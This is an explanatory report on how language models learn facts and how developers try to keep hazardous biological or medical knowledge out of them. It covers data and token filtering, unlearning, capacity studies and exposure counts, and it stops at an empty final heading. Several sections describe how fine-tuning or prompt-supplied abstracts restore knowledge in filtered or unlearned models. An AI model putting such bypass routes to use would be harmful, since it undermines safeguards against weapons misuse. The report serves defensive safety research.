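# What the way language models learn facts implies for controlling what they know

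## What does it mean to control what a model knows?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and as its predictions improve, it learns facts such as capitals, birth dates, drug interactions and the plots of novels. Its developers would rather it did not have some of the facts it learns. Information that could help someone make a biological weapon gets the most attention, but private records raise the same problem. In this report, target knowledge means the facts and skills that a developer wants a model not to have, and retained knowledge means everything the developer wants it to keep.

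Developers have tried leaving particular knowledge out of the training text, removing it from a finished model, and teaching models to recognise what they do not know. Whether these methods work depends on how models learn facts and on what it means for a model to know something.

### Training, and who holds the weights

A model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It calculates these probabilities using its parameters, or weights, which are typically billions of numbers that start out random. At each step of training, the training program runs the model on a batch of real text, measures how badly it predicted each next token, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions.

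The training loss measures "how badly". It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If the model assigned that token a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit, and if it assigned 1 in 1,024, the loss is 10 bits.

The longest stage of training is usually pretraining, on web pages, books, code and whatever else the developer has collected. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. That is nearly 2,000 tokens for every parameter, so the model can't simply store a copy of its training text. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on much less text, that turns the raw predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some of them. It changes the same parameters as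 pretraining, so it can also add new knowledge.

The kind of control a developer needs depends on who can fine-tune the model. When a company runs a model as a service, users send text and get text back, while the parameters stay on the company's machines. The company can monitor the traffic, block requests and withdraw the model. When a developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and train the model further on anything, and nobody can recall the copies. That developer therefore needs the target knowledge to be absent, or at least hard to restore. For a company running a service, it can be enough, up to a point, that the model doesn't reveal the knowledge it has.

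### Five things that "knowing a fact" can mean

Take the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Someone who claims that a model knows this could mean any of the following:

- The model has had exposure to the fact. One exposure is one occasion in training on which the text states or supports it.
- The model stores the fact. Its parameters carry enough information to reproduce it under at least some favourable condition, such as a prompt that repeats the opening of the article where the fact appeared.
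- The model can retrieve the fact when someone asks in ordinary words, without that kind of help.
- The model answers correctly. Retrieval is one way to get there, but a lucky guess or an inference from other facts will also do. And a model that could retrieve the fact still fails here if it refuses to answer.
- The model can judge, before answering, whether it is able to answer. Psychologists call the human version the feeling of knowing.

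A model can store many facts that it can't reliably recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it in the source. It counted the fact as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, two in the same direction as the source text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models tested, stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to retrieve between a quarter and a third of them when answering immediately. When they could reason at length first, they failed to retrieve only 11 or 12 percent.

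Obscurity reduced retrieval much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most-visited. Of the facts it stored, it could directly retrieve 63.3 percent of the obscure ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones. Similarly, reversing a question made most models worse at producing the answer but not at picking it from a list.

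So a wrong answer is weak evidence that the knowledge is missing, and a refusal is even weaker evidence. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that heavily safety-tuned models can score tens of percentage points lower because they refuse questions they could otherwise answer.

### How a fact gets in, and how it fades

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model learns individual facts. They took saved intermediate versions of OLMo, a model with public training data, and resumed pretraining with passages about invented things added to the data. One passage describes a fortieth government of Mars under a prime minister called Zorgon. Because the facts were fictional, earlier exposure could not affect the results. The researchers inserted some passages ten times word for word, a hundred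 steps apart, others ten times in different paraphrases, and others only once. At each step, they measured the probability that the model gave to the right ending of various test sentences.

Each exposure raised that probability almost immediately, but it then fell as training continued on other text. The first exposure raised it the most. Word-for-word repeats raised it more than paraphrases did, but that gain faded faster, and by the end of the run the two gains were about equal. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more per exposure than one with 1 billion. Surprisingly, a model far along in its pretraining gained no more per exposure than the same model at an earlier stage.

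The fading follows a simple rule. Let R be the share of the gain (in log-probability) that survives some number of steps after its peak. Then between step t₁ and a later step t₂,

R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

where a lay between 0.14 and 0.26 for the larger model. The gain loses as much between the 100th step and the 1,000th as it lost between the 10th and the 100th.

Suppose the model starts out giving the name Zorgon a 1 in 10,000 chance as the answer to who governs Mars, and each exposure quadruples that chance. The quadrupling is made up, but the fading between exposures follows the fitted line for paraphrased text, where about half of the logarithmic gain is gone after a hundred steps. That shrinks a quadrupling to a doubling. The first exposure raises the chance to 4 in 10,000, and a hundred steps later it is down to 2. The second raises it to 8, and it fades to 4. The third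 raises it to 16, and it fades to roughly 8. If asked at this point, the model would almost certainly not answer "Zorgon", but the name is eight times more likely than it was at the start, and a fourth exposure would start from there.

If the exposures stop, the gain keeps shrinking. The fitted line, if extended, reaches zero after roughly 90 billion more tokens. Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", meaning that a model would never build up knowledge of a fact that recurs at longer intervals than this, however long training lasted. If so, keeping knowledge out of a model would be easier, because target text that was sparse enough would have no lasting effect. But the threshold is a hypothesis. The researchers followed the fading for only about 6 billion tokens, so the zero point is a long extrapolation, and they measured probabilities without checking what the model would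 actually say. The threshold also depends on the training set-up. When they cut the amount of text per step to a sixteenth, the estimate fell to between 2 and 3 billion tokens.

Natural text is messier than invented passages inserted at fixed intervals. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English Wikipedia after labelling the people, places and things that each passage mentions, including mentions like "he" or "the team". They used the labels to count how often each fact came up, then tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps. The model did better overall on frequent facts. But it went from wrong to right on 8 percent of the facts that had come up in only 1 to 10 passages, and from right to wrong on 5.2 percent of those that had come up in more than 1,000.

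Some of those rare successes may be luck, because the study counts a fact as learned if the model correctly answers a single question about it, and a question about someone's country or religion has few likely answers. Wording also seems to matter. For the most frequent facts, the model did better where the passages named both entities and worse where they relied on pronouns and descriptions, though Gottesman and colleagues did not test whether the wording caused the difference. Either way, the number of documents that touch on a topic is at best a rough guide to which of its facts a model knows.

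### How much a model can hold

A model could perhaps run out of room for target knowledge. Researchers measure capacity, the amount of factual information a model can store, in bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) produced the best-known estimates, in *Physics of Language Models*, by training models on millions of invented biographies. They drew every attribute at random, so they could calculate exactly how much information there was to learn. A birth date picked from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits, and all of a person's attributes together, excluding the name, take 47.6. They used a trained model's loss on these attributes to work out how many of the bits it had stored.

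With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, across a wide range of sizes and shapes. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together.

So we can't rely on lack of room to keep facts out of a model. Storing biographical facts about a million people, at 47.6 bits per person, would need about 24 million parameters, a third of one percent of that 7-billion-parameter model. Infrequent exposure to a fact is a more serious obstacle to learning. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies with seven parts junk text, the model's capacity for biographies fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but by a factor of only 1.3 at 1,000. In a companion paper, they found that models were better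 at extracting a fact when the text stating it was more diverse. A model trained on one fixed biography per person could memorise it word for word and still almost never answer questions about that person, even after fine-tuning to answer such questions.

Later estimates differ from 2 bits. Morris and colleagues got about 3.6 bits per parameter, using strings of random tokens instead of facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) got about 0.8 in another small set-up. The figure evidently depends on what the model has to store and how it is trained.

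*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, October 2026) looked for the smallest model that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly, with up to 40,000 exposures to each. It found that the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts, and it attributed the earlier straight-line results to short training and poor tuning. Capacity would be far greater than previously assumed if this held for large models, but the largest set had only 49,920 facts, and few obscure facts get 40,000 exposures in real pretraining. The parameter count also leaves out the model's token table, which has a row for every person, place and relation and so grows with the data.

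Size still seems to limit how much models in actual use know. Li asked 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, questions about increasingly obscure facts. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. This is in slight tension with the finding by Calderon and colleagues that the best models store nearly everything and fail at retrieval. The most likely explanation is that Li tested more obscure facts. The Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues used are fairly prominent, while Li's hardest questions concern things like the research field of a computer scientist with a few dozen citations.

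### Where a developer can act

Before training, a developer can filter the data by removing documents, or individual tokens, that carry the target knowledge. This reduces the model's exposure to that knowledge, but any filter will miss some of it. During training, the developer can keep a document as context but exclude its sensitive tokens from the loss, or change how often and how late certain material appears.

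Unlearning is further training meant to remove stored knowledge from a finished model. It may only keep the model from retrieving that knowledge, which would help explain why knowledge that seems gone often returns after a little more training. Developers can also fine-tune the model to refuse requests for the knowledge, but this leaves the knowledge in place.

The last chance to intervene is when the model answers. A company can run separate programs that screen requests and replies, or can ask the model to abstain when it is unsure. Abstaining is only as reliable as the model's judgement of its own knowledge. Screening works only if the company controls the machine that the model runs on, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave the screening programs out.

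### Why experiments use stand-ins

Nobody can openly publish a test made of instructions for building a weapon, and training models on such material to study its removal would create the hazard being studied. Experiments therefore use proxies. Invented facts, like those about Zorgon's government, give the cleanest measurements because the researcher controls every exposure to them. Medicine is more realistic. It is harmless to discuss, good exams for it already exist, and it has no clear boundary with the biology a developer would want to keep, which is also a problem when filtering dangerous biology.

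The closest public stand-in for the real target is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which the Center for AI Safety and its collaborators released in 2024. Its 1,273 multiple-choice questions test knowledge that is closely related to hazardous work but doesn't amount to instructions for it. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent, and researchers usually interpret a score near that as a sign that the knowledge is gone.

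A score above chance on a multiple-choice test need not mean that the target knowledge survived, because picking an answer from a list is easier than producing it, and a model can rule out implausible options with general biology that the developer meant to keep. A score at chance shows only that the model did no better than guessing under the conditions of the test. The model may still store the facts but have refused to answer, or training may have damaged its ability to handle the multiple-choice format.

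## How well does filtering the training data work?

Filtering should be the most secure form of control, since nobody can extract from a model something it never learned. But the developer has to find the text to remove among hundreds of millions of documents, and a filter that catches most of it will also remove text the developer wanted to keep.

The most fully documented test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which comes mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, one on ordinary data and the others on filtered versions of it. They wanted to keep the filtered models from learning the hazard-related biology that WMDP-Bio tests, while preserving everything else, including general biology.

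### Finding the documents

The researchers started from 24,453 scientific papers that WMDP's creators had collected as examples of the target knowledge. They used a language model to extract the technical terms from most of these papers. They kept a term only if target papers accounted for at least 40 percent of its appearances in a collection that also contained general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms.

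The first stage of the filter is a text search for these terms. Documents that contain fewer than two of them, about 91.6 percent of the total, went straight into the training data. The search takes very little compute, and it caught 98 percent of the target documents in the researchers' test set. That figure is probably too high. About nine in ten of the target documents in the test set were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them. The rest were ordinary web pages that the search had already flagged, so the test couldn't measure how much target material the search misses on web pages.

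The search also flags too many documents. Only 44 to 58 percent of the test documents it flagged contained target knowledge, because the list includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells" that are common in ordinary biology and medicine.

The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that reads each flagged document and estimates the probability that it contains target knowledge. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 examples. The expert-labelled examples of target knowledge were all scientific papers, so the researchers had another model rewrite them as lectures, exams and articles to prepare the classifier for the variety of text on the web. The classifier rejected any document whose estimated probability was above about 1 percent.

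Running both stages on all the data added 0.83 percent to the computation needed to train a model. Producing examples to train the classifier took about two thirds of the extra computation, an amount that doesn't depend on the size of the model.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion had a larger share of encyclopaedia articles, scientific papers and question-answering text. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the search flagged. These made up 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million, and most were probably harmless. Another version used both stages, with the classifier's cut-off raised to 50 percent, and removed only 0.94 percent.

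### What the filtered models knew

WMDP-Bio is easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, while random guessing would score 25. Three existing language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when shown only the options. The researchers dropped those questions, which left 868.

They also made a version of the test that doesn't list the options. For each of 1,076 questions, they measured the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers separately, and counted the most probable one as its choice. The model therefore couldn't compare the answers and rule some out. Random guessing would still get 25 percent right on average.

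The table gives scores in percent. MMLU is an exam that covers 57 subjects, and the last column averages the MMLU score with those from three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Search only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Search only, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
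| Search and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

When each answer was scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they lost between 40 and 50 percent of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. The remaining lead could come from target facts the filter missed, or from general knowledge of biology that helps the models rule out wrong options. The second explanation seems more likely, because the lead disappears when the models can't see the options together.

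The researchers also checked whether the filtered models were simply worse at taking tests, perhaps because the filter had removed a lot of exam-style text. They trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that the search flagged. Both models gained about two points on the hazard questions, so the gap between them remained.

Filtering didn't clearly lower the general scores. Two of the filtered models scored higher on average than the unfiltered one, mostly because they were better at guessing the last word of a passage. Removing biology papers is unlikely to help with that, so differences of a point or two in the last column probably mean little.

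O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50 percent on the full WMDP-Bio, and it was weaker than other open models of its size. So the experiment shows that filtering can keep a fairly weak model from learning things it would otherwise have partly learned. Stronger models might learn more from whatever the filter misses.

### Training the knowledge back in

The researchers also tested whether someone who downloaded a filtered model could teach it the missing subject. They trained the models further on the target papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this much better than models that had learned the material and then gone through circuit breaking, a kind of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal processing of target text. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering outperformed existing safeguards of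 that kind by more than a factor of ten.

The difference was even clearer after further training on harmless Wikipedia text unrelated to the hazard questions. This training quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on those questions at all. We'd expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the parameters, while filtering keeps it from getting there.

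300 million tokens is a small amount, less than a tenth of a percent of what the models originally trained on. The researchers concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps of training can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, and point out that WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and questions. Text about real hazards may be even harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much of it someone would need.

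Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers have removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and some of the resulting models were easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that specialised facts are precise and come from a small set of documents, so a model that never reads those documents can't produce the facts. Rudeness or willingness to go along with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge. This guess fits the results so far, but they did not test it directly.

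### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Dropping whole documents wastes a lot of text. For example, a web page about water-saving greenhouses might mention in passing that a sterile greenhouse keeps salmonella off the vegetables. A document filter meant to remove medical knowledge must either drop the whole page, including the text about farming, or keep the remark about salmonella.

Short fragments like this can matter. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned some basic French from occasional scraps of it in English training documents. Alec Radford, one of GPT-2's creators, later worked on filtering single tokens. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) chose medicine as the knowledge to remove and biology as the nearest subject they wanted to keep.

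The researchers first needed examples of medical tokens, and labelling them by hand would have taken far too long. They instead applied a sparse autoencoder to Gemma 2, an open 9-billion-parameter model from Google. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. One of Anthropic's Claude models wrote a short description of each feature, and another picked out the medical ones. After the researchers discarded features with unreliable descriptions, about 600 remained.

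The labelling then went in two steps:

1. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of the medical features very strongly (four standard deviations above average).
2. They looked at the neighbours of every labelled token, and labelled a neighbour too if it activated any medical feature at all. They repeated this until nothing changed.

The second step is meant to catch whole phrases that convey medical knowledge, such as "insert the catheter", where only the last word is obviously medical.

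Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire training set would take too much computation, so the researchers used these labels to train a much smaller classifier. It contains two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, because the words on both sides of a word like "virus" help show whether the text is about disease or computers. Both the labels and the classifier's predictions contain errors, and the filter becomes noticeably weaker as errors increase.

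Once the classifier has marked the medical tokens, developers can handle them in two ways. Loss masking keeps a marked token in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a blank placeholder, so the token never reaches the model.

Suppose the text reads "After the cholera outbreak, the city rebuilt its sewers", and the classifier marks only "cholera". With loss masking, the model isn't trained to predict "cholera", but the word is still part of its input when it learns to predict "sewers", so it could learn that the two are related. Removing the word prevents this, but the model then has to learn from a sentence with a word missing.

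### What token filtering achieved

Rathi and Radford compared token and document filters on models with 521 million parameters, varying the strictness so that the filters removed from 3 to 50 percent of all tokens. When the two kinds of filter made a model equally bad at predicting medical text, the token filter did less damage to its predictions of biology text. This is because a token filter can remove a few words from a page and leave the rest for the model to learn from.

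After token removal, the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Document filtering was much weaker by this measure, equivalent to cutting the computation to about 1/30. But prediction loss isn't an entirely fair test, because loss masking interferes directly with learning to predict medical words, and a model could be bad at that and still know some medicine.

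All the filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. The models with token filtering scored lower than the one with document filtering on the US exam and on the medical parts of MMLU. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

The researchers then asked the models to answer common health questions in their own words, and had Claude grade the answers. Models with token filtering gave correct answers roughly 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model. Document filtering also made the answers worse, but by less. Some answers were fluent but false, and others barely made sense. One model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria" and then got stuck repeating the word "bacteria". On ordinary requests unrelated to medicine, the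 filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

These results make document filtering look less impressive than O'Brien's team found. Rathi and Radford measured how much further training on medical text each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed to match the unfiltered one. Models needed 13 times as much after token removal as after RMU, a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering, which is far from a tenfold advantage.

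The two experiments are hard to compare directly because they used different subjects, models and unlearning methods. One likely reason for the gap is that O'Brien's team deliberately removed far too much text, while Rathi and Radford set their filters to balance missed text against wrongly removed text. Medicine is also a much larger subject than the biology in WMDP-Bio, and more of it is scattered through documents about other things. If these differences explain the gap, a document filter works well when the target is narrow and the developer can accept losing everything near it.

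### Information in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information if someone puts it in the prompt, as it would any other text.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could use information supplied in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of one of the target papers, and designed them to be hard for a non-expert working from memory but trivial for one who had the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking was more effective at preventing this, because it interferes with the model's processing of the subject wherever the text comes from. A model with both safeguards was therefore harder to misuse than a model with only one. But none of the models, even those with both, withstood further training combined with an abstract in the prompt.

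This matters more now that many models can search the web and read what they find. O'Brien and colleagues respond that if a search engine can find the information, a person could find it without the model's help, so the model adds little. That is reasonable for a single fact on a single page, but less convincing when the person needs help to understand technical papers or combine several of them, which is much of what people use these models for. The experiment tested only whether models could pick out an answer from a short abstract, not how well a filtered model would manage a longer task in a subject missing from its training data.

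Filtering may still help somewhat in that situation. Rathi and Radford argue that a model without background knowledge would have to work through a hazardous task at length in writing, which would give a company's monitoring programs more chances to notice it. This advantage disappears with a downloaded model, which the company can't monitor.

### What developers do, and what they disclose

Most large developers filter their training data in some way, but they reveal little about how they deal with hazardous knowledge. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues listed OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic among the companies that had publicly mentioned filtering out harmful content. None of them had given precise details of what or how much they removed, or how they checked that the filter worked. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who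 worked on the study, called the companies "incredibly secretive" and said they kept quiet for competitive reasons and out of concern about copyright.

Anthropic published the most detailed account at about the same time. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one with documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one without. At the filter setting they highlight, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on harmless subjects did not drop significantly.

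That is a modest effect, but the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so there was not much to remove. The comparison of classifiers is more instructive, because it suggests that a classifier can do very well on artificial examples and still filter real data poorly. The researchers tested several classifiers on harmful and harmless documents written by Claude. The most accurate was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that worked from written instructions. It was too expensive to run on everything, so they used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. Models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the hazard questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the documents in their test.

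Anthropic presented this as an experiment, and Chen and colleagues do not say whether the company used the filter for any model it released.

OpenAI has been more specific about gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it published in August 2025. In the model card, the company reports filtering out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with filters built for the earlier model GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of how someone might misuse gpt-oss, adds that the company cut several biology datasets by about half. Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than filtering out the target documents. A fact that appears in many of the documents would still get plenty of exposures, though losing half could make a real difference for a fact that was already rare.

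The company's descriptions of its closed models are vaguer. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card (2025) mentions filtering to "mitigate potential risks" and gives sexual content involving minors as an example of what the company tries to exclude. GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a general data-processing pipeline and the removal of personal information. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text "filtered for quality and safety" but names no filter for hazardous knowledge. OpenAI may well still use one, but outsiders can't tell from these descriptions, let alone judge how well it works.

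Some developers of genome models, which learn from DNA sequences in much the same way as language models learn from text, have also filtered their training data. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. The target data is easier to find in this case than in web text, because sequence databases usually record which organism each genome comes from, while web pages have no such label.

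### The cost to science

Filtering can also remove knowledge that scientists need. The biology behind a dangerous virus overlaps with the biology behind vaccines, and WMDP-Bio includes questions about viral vectors, which doctors also use to deliver gene therapies. To make a model unhelpful to someone with bad intentions, a developer might have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the model would no longer be useful to researchers.

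So far, filtering has caused only small measured losses in models' other abilities. O'Brien's strictest filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the version that added the classifier for the last stage of training lowered it by only 0.1 points. In that version, the researchers replaced the removed documents with ones that the search had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so the model still got plenty of ordinary science. Rathi and Radford saw a slight loss in biology, and when they made their filters stricter, predictions got worse on non-medical text as well. Chen and colleagues found that overly strict filtering mainly harmed chemistry and biology, but they saw no significant loss at the setting they chose.

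But these tests mostly don't measure how filtering affects the people who would lose the most from it. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college questions to check that their models still knew harmless biology. They left out MMLU's questions on virology and medical genetics because these overlapped too much with WMDP-Bio. That makes sense for separating the target knowledge from everything else, but it also excludes the fields where a filter is likely to do the most damage. A model can pass a college biology exam and still be of little use to someone who develops vaccines, and none of these studies tested how useful their models were to working scientists.

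Discarding text might also make models worse more generally. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that sufficiently large models, if trained for long enough, did better without filters that remove low-quality web pages. Those filters removed between 50 and 98 percent of the text, though, so the result is only weak evidence about a hazard filter that removes 8 percent or less.

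Filtering might hinder science less if different people got different models. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully knowledgeable one to approved users. The company could make the second model by training the filtered one further on the missing material, instead of starting from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues propose keeping the sensitive knowledge in a separate database that the model can consult only when it is working for a trusted user. The model's ability to use information in its prompt would then become an advantage.

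OpenAI already restricts access in a similar way. According to Notebookcheck, a technology news site, only trusted companies can use GPT-6 Astra's full abilities in biology. This doesn't mean that the public version lacks the underlying knowledge. Such a restriction also depends on the company keeping the weights private.

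## How many leaked documents are enough for a model to learn a fact?

The number varies widely. In one experiment described below, a single exposure changed a model's answers, while in another, 3,000 exposures taught a model almost nothing. Whether a model learns a fact depends on how many leaked documents state it, what share of the training text they make up, how far apart they appear in it, how much their wording varies, how large the model is, and how easily the model could have guessed the fact anyway.

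If 5,000 documents state a fact, a filter with 99 percent recall misses 50 of them. Under a count rule, those 50 exposures would have the same effect in any training run. Under a share rule, they would have less effect in a larger corpus. Under a forgetting rule, the model would learn the fact only if each exposure came before it lost what it had gained from the previous one. There is evidence for all three rules, and they often lead to different conclusions about whether 50 exposures are enough.

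### What a filter leaves behind

A filter with 99 percent recall can leave the density of target material above 1 percent of its original level. Removing documents shrinks the corpus, so a developer who wants to train for the same length of time has to replace them with more documents from the same source. Some of the replacements also contain target knowledge, and the filter misses some of those too.

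Let p be the share of documents that contain target knowledge, and r the filter's recall. Of the original corpus, a share 1 − p contains no target knowledge and stays, and a share p(1 − r) leaks. Leaked documents therefore make up p(1 − r) / [(1 − p) + p(1 − r)] of what the model trains on. Dividing by the original density, p, gives the residual share:

residual share = (1 − r) / [(1 − p) + p(1 − r)]

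*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) applies this formula to models trained on records of chess games. The filter targets games in which a player gives check, which make up 94.2 percent of the total. Out of 1,000 games, a filter with 99 percent recall keeps the 58 without a check and misses about 9 of the other 942. About 14 percent of the remaining games therefore contain a check. The residual share is 0.15, so removing 99 percent of the target games reduces their density by less than a factor of seven.

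For a topic in 0.5 percent of documents, roughly astronomy's share of the web text that Marosi and Antal used, the residual share is 0.01, which matches the naive estimate. Hazardous biology is much closer in frequency to astronomy than to check. Even if all the documents that O'Brien's search flagged, 8.42 percent of the total, had been real targets, the residual share would have been only 0.011. The correction matters for skills that appear almost everywhere in the data, such as basic laboratory technique in a collection of biology papers.

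For most facts, then, the filter's recall matters most. At 98 percent recall, 100 of the 5,000 documents leak, and at 90 percent, 500 do. These figures are averages over a whole topic, so a filter could catch every document about one fact and miss most of those about another because they use words that weren't in its training examples.

### Counting exposures

The most direct test of the count rule is to control how often a model sees each fact. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into web text, a billion tokens in all, and trained a model with about 40 million parameters on it. Each biography appeared between 1 and 256 times, in varying sentences. They then gave the model the start of a sentence, such as one about a person's employer, and checked whether it continued correctly. The model rarely learned facts it had seen eight times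 or fewer. Recall rose from 20 to 80 percent between roughly 10 and 100 exposures, so by this measure the 50 leaked documents would probably be enough.

That study mainly tested low-precision training, which saves computation by using 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. On web text, the 4-bit models needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, although their overall prediction loss was only 2 percent worse. So an engineering choice unrelated to filtering can change how many leaks a developer can tolerate while barely changing the loss, which is the usual measure of training progress.

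Learning can also be more gradual. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) tested models with 360 million parameters on multiple-choice questions about invented facts. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, quickly up to about 300 and then more slowly, and levelled off around 1,000.

It is harder to count how often a text states a real fact. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters on English Wikipedia. For each fact, they counted the sentences that mention both of its parts, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer. They then gave each model several versions of a statement, each with a different answer, and took the version the model scored as most probable as its choice. The models chose correctly for 79 to 89 percent of facts with at least 1,024 such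 sentences, and for 26 to 33 percent of facts with fewer.

Christoph and colleagues doubted that there is any clear point at which a model has learned a fact, since a model can get a question right at one stage of training and wrong later. They fitted a smooth curve instead:

probability of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

Here x is the number of matching sentences, and α measures how much a model gains from each. For the best model, α was 0.12. The curve predicts 12 percent accuracy on a fact with no matching sentences, 45 percent with 50, and 68 percent with 5,000. It underestimates accuracy on common facts, because the model correctly answered 85 percent of those with 1,024 or more matching sentences. Whether we use the curve or the measured accuracy, cutting the matching sentences from 5,000 to 50 would remove only about half of the accuracy gained from them.

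The counts are unreliable, and whether they are too high or too low depends on the method. A sentence can mention an aircraft and a company without stating that one built the other, so Christoph's method overcounts some facts. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* suggests that such overcounting may be why studies of natural text find slower learning than studies of invented facts. Searching for exact copies of a sentence gives only a minimum count because, as *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out, it misses copies with different punctuation or a curly quotation mark.

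A single exposure sometimes has a visible effect. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, invented biographies and exam questions into the training data up to 256 times each, then trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. On three of the question sets, the models trained on 100 billion tokens were more likely to answer a question correctly if it had appeared just once in their training data than if it hadn't appeared at all.

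The same study shows that the number of copies needed depends heavily on what someone asks. After training on 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model could supply a missing detail almost every time if the prompt included most of the others. It did much worse when given only the person's name. A model could also memorise one detail from a biography but not another.

### When thousands of exposures teach nothing

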